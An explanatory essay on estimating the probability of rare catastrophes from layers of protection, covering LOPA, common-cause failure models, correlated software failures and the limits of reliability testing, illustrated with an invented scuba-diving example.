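# Estimating the Risk of Rare Catastrophes from Layers of Protection

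## How layers of protection become a probability

A layer of protection is any safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, whether a device, a person or a procedure. Nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and drilling rigs all have several. So does a scuba diver, who may carry spare gas, dive with a partner and practise an emergency ascent. A catastrophe happens only if every layer fails on the same occasion, and engineers often estimate how likely that is by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

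Analysts multiply the layers' failure probabilities because they have too few severe accidents to calculate a rate directly. An insurer can work out the rate of car crashes by dividing crashes by miles driven, but the worst accidents have happened only a few times or never. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft written for the US regulator of offshore drilling, note that severe accidents are too infrequent to calibrate a model against experience. Tests don't supply the missing data either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, according to Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability. A single part would have to run on a test bench for about 114,000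 years to reach a billion hours.

Downer traces the solution to this problem to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them gave. This is an example of redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function, so that one can fail without harm. Engineers soon saw that redundancy also let them calculate very low failure probabilities without more testing. If a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, then two such parts have a 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001 chance of both failing. But this calculation is right only if the two parts fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Much of Downer's paper is about this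 condition.

### From first fault to accident

The first failure or upset in an accident is the initiating event. On a drilling rig it might be a "kick", in which fluid from the surrounding rock pushes into the well. Cross and Youngblood describe an accident scenario as an initiating event, followed by one or more "pivotal events" and then an end state. After a kick, the pivotal events include whether the blowout preventer (a stack of heavy valves on top of the well) seals the well, and the end state is either a well under control or oil in the sea. Analysts draw the possibilities as an event tree, which forks at each pivotal event into a branch for success and a branch for failure. The catastrophe is usually at the end of the path that takes the failure branch at every fork.

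On that path, an initiating event has a frequency, such as once in ten years or once in 10,000 dives, and a layer has a probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when someone or something calls on the layer to work. A fire extinguisher that has hung on a wall for twenty years without a fire has had no demands, so its record gives no information about how often it would fail.

### What a layer needs in order to work

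Divers have all three common kinds of protective layer: spare equipment, a second person and an emergency procedure. Each depends on different things going right.

Some spare equipment shares the load all the time, like the extra engines on an airliner, while other spares sit idle until needed, like a backup generator. An idle spare works only if something detects that the main part has failed and switches over, and if the spare hasn't broken while idle. Downer cites the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a second slide that the system rarely used. The FAA complained in 1995 that this slide could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods.

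For divers, the spare is a reserve of breathing gas. The eCFR's *Commercial Diving Operations* (1977), the section of US federal regulations that covers professional divers, defines an adequate diver-carried reserve as enough gas to reach the surface or another supply, or to last until a standby diver arrives. Working scuba divers must start with the reserve valve closed, which makes it hard to use up the reserve without noticing, and must stop work when they start breathing from it. The rules allow either a reserve cylinder with its own regulator (the valve that delivers gas at a breathable pressure) or one that feeds the diver's existing breathing apparatus, but only the first helps if that apparatus fails.

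The second person is the buddy. In the buddy system, each diver backs up the other by checking equipment, noticing trouble and carrying out a rescue, and the federal definition requires the pair to stay in continuous contact in the water. For a rescue to work, the buddy also has to notice that something is wrong, reach the other diver, have enough gas for two, and hand it to somebody who may be panicking. People make good backups in that they can improvise when a fault occurs that no designer foresaw. But as Downer points out, watching a stable system for a very rare failure is boring and gives the watcher little practice in responding to one.

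An emergency procedure is a rehearsed action for when the other layers have failed. A diver's is to swim to the surface, which needs no extra equipment but does need training and a clear way up. The federal rules generally require divers on surface-supplied or mixed gas to carry a reserve wherever the layout of the site blocks a direct ascent. In technical and saturation diving, the diver's body has absorbed so much gas that a quick ascent can injure or kill, even in open water. Clarke, in *Redundancy*, compares a free ascent in these conditions to descending in an aeroplane at night in cloud. These divers therefore have one layer fewer than the standard list suggests.

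### The chain rule

The correct way to combine these numbers is the chain rule of probability. For three layers:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails, given that layer 1 failed) × P(layer 3 fails, given that layers 1 and 2 failed)

This requires no assumption about the layers. The probability of B given A is defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so the probability of both equals P(A) × P(B given A), and the same step applies to each further layer. Every term, including the first, is also conditional on the initiating event. For a backup generator, the relevant figure is how often it fails to start in the kind of storm that cuts the mains, which may differ from how often it fails to start in a routine test.

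Two layers are independent if layer 2 fails just as often after layer 1 has failed as it does at any other time. In that special case, P(layer 2 fails, given that layer 1 failed) equals P(layer 2 fails), so the analyst can multiply figures that other people collected for each layer separately. This is very convenient because figures for single layers are easy to find, while figures for how often a layer fails after its neighbours have failed are not. Cross and Youngblood advise analysts to keep splitting events into smaller ones until they can reasonably treat the pieces as independent. However, splitting events cannot establish that the pieces are independent, because that depends on the rig.

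### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry has turned the multiplication into a routine method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published the standard book on it in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the book's principal authors, mostly lists ways people misuse the method, but it also estimates that analysts have carried out several million LOPA studies.

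Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, set the procedure out in eight steps. Suppose that a control loop fails, pressure climbs in a vessel, and the vessel may burst and kill one worker. With their example values, the analysis goes like this:

1. Management sets a target frequency for harm of that severity. For a single death it is 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.
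2. The team gives the initiating event a frequency. Control loops fail about 0.1 times per year.
3. The team allows for enabling conditions, such as the share of the year in which the vessel is in use. This one runs all year, so the factor is 1.
4. The team allows for conditional modifiers, such as the chance that somebody is standing nearby. Here the cautious choice is again 1.
5. The team lists the safeguards and keeps those that qualify as independent layers: an operator who responds to a high-pressure alarm, and a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.
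6. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand, 0.1 for the operator and 0.01 for the valve.
7. The analyst multiplies: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.
8. The analyst compares the result with the target. It just passes. Had it come out ten times too high, the plant would have needed another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

A vessel can burst for more than one reason, though. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, tells analysts to repeat the calculation for every initiating event that leads to the same harm and add up the results. The sum leaves out any initiating event that nobody thought of.

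The values in steps 2 and 6 usually come from a company list. Typical entries, again from Kazarians and Busby, are these:

| Event | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 per year |
| Operator makes an error in a task done more than once a month | 0.1 per year |
| Operator makes an error in a task done less often | 0.01 per year |
| Operator fails to respond to an abnormal condition | 0.1 per demand |
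| Safety interlock fails | 0.1 per demand |
| One spring-operated relief valve fails | 0.01 per demand |
| Two spring-operated relief valves both fail | 0.001 per demand |

These are orders of magnitude, and analysts round them in the cautious direction, so a measured failure probability of 0.07 is entered as 0.1. The rounding hides a lot of spread. AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs*, a table from the 2001 book, lists published failure probabilities for relief valves from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, and gives 1 in 100 for screening. Two independent valves at 0.01 each would have a combined failure probability of 0.0001, but the usual credit, shown in the last row above, is 0.001. It is ten times worse presumably because two similar valves can fail for the same reason.

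Step 5 requires most of the skill in LOPA. The British guidance has three tests for a layer. It must be effective, which means that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, all without help from another layer. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. It must also be auditable, so that somebody can check periodically that it still works. A high-level alarm on a tank is not a layer by itself, because it can't close a valve. The layer consists of the alarm, the operator and the valve that the operator shuts. Kazarians and Busby list seven tests in current use. Three of them (independence, functionality and auditability) are much the same as the British tests. The other four are integrity (the layer's design and upkeep deliver the claimed failure probability), reliability (the layer is in service whenever it may be needed), security against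 unauthorised changes, and a formal process for approving changes.

Applying these tests to the vessel can raise the estimated risk a hundredfold. If the operator's alarm takes its reading from the same control loop that failed, the operator gets no credit, and the estimated frequency rises tenfold. The relief valve may also deserve less credit. Many plants put block valves on either side of it so that maintenance crews can isolate it, and crews sometimes forget to reopen them. Bridges and colleagues report that in several companies' studies relief valves failed on 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands, while the chance of finding a block valve wrongly closed was about 1 to 4 per cent, even when a tag marked it as sealed open. The committee behind a 2015 handbook therefore set the failure probability for such a relief valve at 0.1 until the site can prove that it does better. With both corrections,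 and the same equipment, the estimated frequency of the worker's death is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year, or once in a century instead of once in 10,000 years.

The method's originators state, "If the IPLs [independent protection layers] are not independent, LOPA cannot be used." When layers are not independent, the analyst has to use event trees and fault trees, which can represent shared parts explicitly. The originators allow the same work group to count only once in a scenario, so a second operator on the same shift adds nothing. They also observe that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. At most sites, therefore, the usual 0.1 probability of failure for a human response comes from published sources rather than from tests at the site.

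### A dive in four numbers

Here is the same calculation for a diver. All four figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. A diver loses breathing gas on 1 dive in 10,000. The reserve cylinder fails 1 time in 50, the buddy fails to supply gas 1 time in 10, and the emergency ascent fails 1 time in 5. Multiplying,

1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/25,000,000,

or one death in 25 million dives. None of the layers is especially good, and the last is poor, yet together they make the loss of gas look like a negligible risk.

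Out of 25 million dives, 2,500 involve a loss of gas. On 50 of those the reserve fails too. On 5 of the 50 the buddy also fails, and on 1 of those 5 the diver doesn't survive the ascent. The buddy's 1 in 10 therefore applies only to the 50 dives on which the diver has already lost two supplies of gas, and the ascent's 1 in 5 applies only to the 5 on which the buddy has failed too.

A LOPA analyst would not accept the estimate of one death in 25 million dives. The analyst would cautiously round the reserve's chance of failure up from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. The ascent would get no credit, because under a rule in Purdue University's teaching slides on LOPA, a layer counts only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold. These two changes raise the estimate to one death in a million dives. A strict reading of the work-group rule raises it further, because the person who opens the reserve valve and the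 buddy who comes to help belong to the same two-person team. If the team counts only once, the estimate is one death in 100,000 dives, 250 times the original. These rules are deliberately crude and may well overstate the danger, but they were written by people who have seen many such multiplied probabilities come out too small.

John D. Cook, a consultant in mathematics and statistics, is similarly wary. When he hears of a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, he translates it to one in a million and calls even that optimistic, because tiny probabilities often come from wrongly assumed independence or a lack of imagination. The diving example could have both problems. It has only one initiating event, assumes that the way up is open, and uses four figures that somebody would have to measure. A club could check the rate of gas loss against its dive logs, and a workshop could test reserve cylinders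 by the hundred, but nobody can easily collect the 50 dives on which the buddy's figure has to hold. The weakest assumption could be one of the four numbers, the short list of things that can go wrong, or the idea that a buddy who fails 1 time in 10 on ordinary dives will do no worse on those 50.

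## What happens to the product when failures are correlated

If buddies fail on more than 1 in 10 of the 50 dives on which the reserve has already failed, the two failures are positively correlated and the product is too small. The error grows with the number of dives on which both fail. It can reach at most a factor of 10, because both can fail on no more than 50 dives, and multiplying the probabilities gives 5.

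### The limit on joint failure

All the layers can't fail together more often than the best layer fails, because every occasion on which they all fail is also an occasion on which the best one fails:

P(all layers fail) ≤ the smallest of the layers' own failure probabilities

The diver's best layer is the reserve, which fails 1 time in 50. A loss of gas kills the diver only if every layer fails, so it kills at most 1 time in 50, no matter how the failures are correlated. With one loss of gas in 10,000 dives, the risk is at most one death in 500,000 dives. This is 50 times the risk of one in 25 million calculated by assuming independence. Correlation can also lower the risk, to zero if the layers never all fail on the same dive. The three failure rates of 1/50, 1/10 and 1/5 are compatible with any risk between zero and one in 500,000.

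An analyst with good data on one layer can use the limit without knowing anything about the others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make the same point about systems with two channels, which are sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. Adding a second, different channel cannot make a single-channel system worse. This is true only if one working channel is enough. Many systems take a majority vote instead, and if three computers vote, two wrong ones can overrule the right one.

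### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more layers fail from the same cause. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, give the example of two pressure sensors on one vessel. Both can fail if solids plug the pipe connection they share, or if somebody miscalibrates them. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. Analysts find coupling factors mostly by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, location, maintenance staff or written procedure.

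Analysts can include a known shared cause as a separate event in the fault tree. For shared causes they can't list individually, they most often use the beta-factor model. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect only that channel and those that disable every channel at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the channel's failures that disable every channel.

Suppose that two identical channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and that β is 0.1.

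- Shared causes disable both channels with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
- Each channel fails from its own causes with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009.
- Both channels fail from their own causes on the same demand with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081.

The total is 0.00010081, or about 1 in 10,000. Independence would give 1 in a million, so a beta factor of only 10 per cent makes the pair 100 times less reliable than the simple product. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first line, and further identical channels don't change that line:

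| Identical channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,920 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The third channel lowers the risk by less than 1 per cent. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 would nearly halve it, so an engineer with money for a third pump might do better to move the second one into another room. Adding channels can never bring the chance that all of them fail below β times the chance that a single channel fails. With β at 0.1, redundancy can therefore reduce the risk by at most a factor of ten compared with a single channel.

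Under the beta-factor model, each part must also be more reliable than if failures were independent. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) repeats an older calculation for a system that needs two of its three channels to work and may fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Each channel could fail on 18 demands in 1,000 if the channels were independent, but on only about 5 with realistic beta factors.

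Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, staff training and control of temperature and humidity. According to Rausand, the answers lead to a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The measured values in Littlewood's paper are mostly higher, ranging from 7 to 40 per cent.

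A single β also assumes that shared failures stay a fixed fraction of all failures, which Littlewood doubts. Better parts and more testing may remove faults that affect only one channel but leave the shared ones. Suppose that engineers improve the channels above until each fails on only 2 demands in 10,000, but shared causes still disable both on 1 demand in 10,000. The true β has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. An analyst who kept the old value would predict that the pair fails on about 1 demand in 50,000, when it still fails on 1 in 10,000. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes one way the shared fraction could rise in software. Some kinds of testing, such as running two programs side by side and comparing their answers, make each program more reliable but also make their remaining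 failures more alike.

### The alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables every channel in a group. The model therefore leaves out partial failures, such as a technician miscalibrating two of three sensors.

The alpha-factor model allows for this by counting failure events of each size. For a group of three channels, α₁ is the fraction of failure events in which one channel fails, α₂ the fraction in which exactly two fail together, and α₃ the fraction in which all three do. These fractions are fairly easy to estimate because the analyst only has to sort past failure events by size. Estimating the probability of each size of event directly would also require a count of the demands on which nothing failed, which plants may not have.

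As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a plant has recorded 100 failure events in groups of three channels: 95 single failures, 4 double and 1 triple. The alphas are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The events include 95 + 8 + 3 = 106 failures of individual channels. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, then 106 channel failures correspond to a probability of 0.001, and the rest is proportion:

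- A particular channel is part of a triple failure with probability 0.001 × 3/106 = 0.000028.
- A particular channel is part of a double failure with probability 0.001 × 8/106 = 0.000075. It has two possible partners, so each particular pair has half of this, or 0.000038.

All three channels therefore fail together about 1 time in 35,000. Coincidences between separate events add very little to this probability. An analyst who applied only a beta factor to the same records would see that 11 of the 106 channel failures were shared, set β at 0.104, and treat every shared failure as a failure of all three channels. The resulting estimate, about 1 in 9,600, is nearly four times too high.

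A third channel also helps more in the more detailed model. With these alphas, a particular pair fails together about 1 time in 15,000, so adding a third channel more than halves the risk. A third identical channel barely helps in the beta-factor model partly because that model assumes every shared failure disables all the channels. The benefit in a real plant depends on how many of its shared failures disable only some of them.

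*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) similarly compares several models of simultaneous failure. When the models have the same β for two components, they give the same results for every pair and differ only for larger groups. A single β is therefore enough for two channels, but for three or more the analyst also has to know or assume something about how many channels fail together.

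Risk assessments for US nuclear power plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or a closely related one. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer version that also accounts for the causes of failures, which is meant to make the estimates more accurate.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Beta and alpha factors measure how often channels fail together but don't explain why. For identical pumps in one room, the reason is usually obvious. It is less obvious why two programs should fail on the same occasion if separate teams wrote them without any contact. Multiversion programming runs several separately written programs for one task and takes the majority answer, in the hope that the programs won't fail together. According to Littlewood and colleagues, its early users seem to have assumed that programs written independently would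 also fail independently.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 report for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee proved that this doesn't follow. They imagined the set of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on x. Later papers call θ(x) the difficulty of x. For flight-control software, level flight in calm air would have a very low difficulty, and landing in severe wind shear a higher one.

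The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a program at random and a demand at random. The program fails with a probability equal to the average difficulty, which is written E[θ].
2. Pick a second program separately from the first. On one particular demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the picks were separate, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Average this over all the demands. Both programs fail on a random demand with probability E[θ²].
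4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

So

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the estimate an analyst gets by assuming independence, and the second, a variance, is the error in that estimate. The variance is zero if every demand is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so on average the independence calculation is either exactly right or too optimistic.

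Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the probability of tails across the two conditions. Neither coin affects the other, and under either condition they are independent. But when the condition is unknown, a tail on the first coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and so makes a tail on the second more likely too.

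An error of 0.01 in 0.25 hardly matters. The error is far larger when most demands are easy and a few are very hard, which is what one would expect of a reliable system. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99 per cent of demands correctly. The other 1 per cent consists of four demands, on which between 10 and 70 per cent of programs fail:

| Demand | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ |
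|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

A random program fails on 0.0058 of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0058 squared, or 0.000034, of demands. Averaging θ² over the table gives 0.0037, about 110 times as much. Dividing 0.0037 by 0.0058 gives the conditional probability used in the chain rule, so once the first program has failed, the second fails 64 per cent of the time. Adding the second program therefore cuts the failure rate by about a third instead of by a factor of 170.

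A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. Programs that failed on 40 per cent of demands of every kind would fail independently, even though they would be useless. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra programs a designer might need because of the effect. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, with an average failure probability of 0.0002. Under that distribution, a designer would need 17 programs to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

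Adding programs to a majority vote can make it more likely to fail. Suppose 60 per cent of programs fail on a certain kind of demand. A single program then fails on 60 per cent of those demands, a majority of three fails on 65 per cent, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as more programs are added.

The theorem is about averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair may share no failures or fail on exactly the same demands. Nobody can calculate the variance for a new project, because measuring θ(x) would take many separately written programs and a real project has two or three. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the error but not its size. Experiments from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's in 1986 onward have supported that direction. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by AI agents failed together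 on 429 test cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a model, published by R. P. Hughes in 1987, that replaces demands with operating environments, some more stressful than others. Hughes counted maintenance policy as part of the environment. If two emergency pumps each fail to start 1 time in 10 and every environment is equally stressful, both fail together 1 time in 100. If instead one environment in ten stops every pump of that type and the others stop none, both fail together 1 time in 10, and the second pump adds no protection. A single pump's failure record would look the same in both cases.

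### Deliberate diversity

Diversity is redundancy that uses different means, chosen so that they are less likely to fail for the same reason. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the two teams differ only by chance. A manager could instead make them use different programming languages or testing methods, hoping that what one team finds hard the other will find easy.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method of development now has its own difficulty for each demand, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B. On a given demand, a program from each method fails with probability θA(x) × θB(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

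P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same demands. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. In Eckhardt and Lee's coin example, suppose the second coin has the opposite bias, so that it lands tails with probability 0.6 when the first does so with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.4 when the first does so with probability 0.6. Each coin still lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 that independence would give. In principle, deliberately different layers can therefore fail together less often than independent ones.

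Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system, and suggest it may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They report one set of data in which the correlation was negative, but it came from a rather contrived experiment, and finding the negative correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) still describes experimental evidence on forced diversity as scarce, especially for large numbers of programs.

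Rausand gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. When one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. More often, one machine's outage makes the other more likely to fail, because it has to take over the load.

The weaker claim for diversity is better supported. Even when the covariance is positive, two programs made by different methods of equal quality should fail together less often than two made by the same method, because the two sets of difficulties are unlikely to match exactly. The methods must be of similar quality, because if method B produces much worse programs than method A, a program from each may fail together more often than two from A, even if their faults are very different.

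A diver's reserve cylinder, buddy and emergency ascent are layers of protection with almost no parts in common, so a fault tree of the equipment would show few connections between them. But they all have to work for the same diver in the same situation, and some situations make all three more likely to fail.

### The dive with two kinds of gas loss

Suppose that in 2 per cent of gas losses the diver panics or is trapped, perhaps inside a wreck. A panicking diver may fumble the reserve valve or fight off the buddy, and a trapped one can't swim to the surface. In these cases, let the reserve fail with probability 0.5, and the buddy and the ascent each fail with probability 0.9. As before, the figures are invented.

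To isolate the effect of correlation, each layer's overall failure rate has to stay where it was, at 1 in 50, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. The layers must then do slightly better than that in the other 98 per cent of gas losses:

- Reserve: (0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.98 = 0.0102
- Buddy: (0.1 − 0.02 × 0.9) / 0.98 = 0.0837
- Ascent: (0.2 − 0.02 × 0.9) / 0.98 = 0.1857

Littlewood and colleagues give the formula for combining them. Within each kind of situation, multiply the layers' failure probabilities. Then weight each product by how often that situation occurs, and add:

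0.02 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.98 × (0.0102 × 0.0837 × 0.1857) = 0.0081 + 0.00016 = 0.00826

Assuming independence, the probability was 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.0004. The new figure is about 21 times higher. With one gas loss in 10,000 dives, the risk rises from one death in 25 million dives to one in 1.2 million. The highest risk that any correlation could produce is one death in 500,000 dives, which is less than two and a half times as high.

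Here is the same result as a count over 25 million dives, with 2,500 gas losses. The middle rows show how often each layer would fail if every one of those divers had to rely on it:

| | Ordinary gas losses | Trapped or panicking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas losses | 2,450 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Reserve fails | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Buddy fails | 205 | 45 | 250 |
| Ascent fails | 455 | 45 | 500 |
| All three fail | 0.4 | 20.2 | 20.6 |

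The totals for the three layers are the same as in the original calculation. Only the last row has changed, from 1 death to about 21. Half of the reserve's 50 failures now happen to divers whose buddy and ascent will probably fail too. In the chain rule, the buddy now fails 49 per cent of the time after the reserve has failed, instead of 10 per cent, and the ascent fails 84 per cent of the time after both have failed, instead of 20 per cent.

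This is why testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. If somebody tested the reserve on a perfectly representative sample of gas losses, it would fail 1 time in 50, whether or not its failures coincided with the buddy's. Separate tests of the buddy and the ascent would likewise give 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. More tests would make all three figures more precise, but their product would still be 21 times too small, because testing one layer at a time does not record which failures happen on the same dive.

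Real tests would probably do worse, because tests in a workshop or a swimming pool reproduce only the ordinary cases and leave out those such as a diver trapped in a wreck. In the ordinary cases, the layers fail with probabilities of 0.0102, 0.0837 and 0.1857. Multiplying these by the rate of gas loss gives one death in 63 million dives, which is about 50 times too low. Waiting for real emergencies would be slow, because a club would need about half a million dives to see 50 gas losses. Even then, there would be roughly a one in three chance that none of them involved a trapped or panicking diver.

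Relying on the product also leads to poor choices about what to improve. If better training made buddies perfect in ordinary gas losses but changed nothing in the other 2 per cent, the buddy's overall failure rate would fall from 10 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The dive would be more than five times safer according to the simple product, but the real number of deaths would fall only from 20.6 to 20.2. Nearly all of the deaths are among trapped and panicking divers, so cutting those cases from 2 per cent of gas losses to 1 per cent would roughly halve the risk.

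The true risk may be higher than even one death in 1.2 million dives. The calculation treats the layers as independent within each kind of gas loss, but within each kind, trapped or ordinary, some divers are in a worse position than others. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a class to be positively correlated as well, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. For software, they therefore suggest that a regulator treat a sum of this kind as the lowest failure probability anyone may claim for the system.

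A record of which layers failed on the same dive would reveal the correlation. If the reserve and the buddy failed independently, we would expect both to fail on 5 of 2,500 dives with a gas loss, whereas the model with trapped and panicking divers predicts about 25. That difference would be easy to detect, but observing 2,500 gas losses would take 25 million dives.

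## How small a failure probability can be justified

A diving club that distrusted the result of multiplying the layers' failure probabilities could count deaths instead. The smaller the risk it wanted to demonstrate, the more dives it would need. The same arithmetic limits what tests of an aircraft computer or a reactor's shutdown system can show.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that a layer fails on each demand with probability p. If one demand doesn't affect the next, the layer gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean demands can rule out any p that would have made such a run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means less than a 5 per cent chance, the largest p the tester can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close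 to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. A workshop that tests reserve cylinders 150 times without a failure can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they fail no more than 1 time in 50. A single failure in the 150 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 32. The true probability may be far below 3/n, but n tests without a failure aren't enough to show that.

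Demonstrating the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens this, but Butler and Finelli (1991) note in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Ten copies would run for an average of 114,000 years before the first failure, and 10,000 copies for 114 years.

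Service records are also too short to demonstrate the standard of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, repeat one explanation of where that figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic faults, and the fleet should get through its life without one, each fault can have a rate of only about one in a billion hours. But even if the fleet flew all 10 million hours without an accident, that record would only support a claim that the rate is no more than one in 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times the rate the standard allows.

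Debugging a program doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli reanalysed an experiment in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on 0.08 per cent after five repairs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours at one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. Most such software handles inputs far more often than once a minute, which raises the testing time to tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

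Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, which takes 30,000 demands without a failure to show. Even this requires test demands that occur in the same proportions as real ones, and a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct. British assessors commonly reject claims below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for a single system. Yet *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports a claim of 1 in a billion demands for the combined safety systems of one British reactor design. Justifying such a figure requires an argument as well as a test record.

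### Why testing can't establish independence

The usual argument for a very small failure probability is redundancy. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which fails on one run in a million, and combine their outputs by majority vote. The system fails when two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 in a trillion per run, because there are three possible pairs. At one run a second, the probability of failure in an hour is about 1 in 93 million. Without assuming independence, the same three test results are compatible with an hourly probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100, which is Butler and Finelli's rough upper limit.

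Checking the independence assumption separately would take as long as testing the whole system. For two versions, the product of their failure probabilities leaves out the covariance described above. To rely on the product, a tester has to show that the covariance is negligible, which means showing that the two versions almost never fail together. The voting system fails whenever any two versions do, so its failure rate can be below one in a billion hours only if every pair fails together less often than that. The tester therefore has to demonstrate a rate below one in a billion hours for the pair, which again requires 342,000 years of testing.

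In the diving example, a diver needs the buddy's gas once in 500,000 dives, so it would take 15 million dives to observe the 30 clean rescues needed to support the buddy's failure probability of 1 in 10. A diver needs the emergency ascent once in 5 million dives, so it would take 75 million dives to observe the 15 clean ascents needed to support its failure probability of 1 in 5. Supporting a risk of death of 1 in 25 million by counting deaths directly would also take 75 million dives. Measuring the last term of the chain rule therefore takes as many dives as measuring the whole risk, unless the club can stage the earlier failures realistically.

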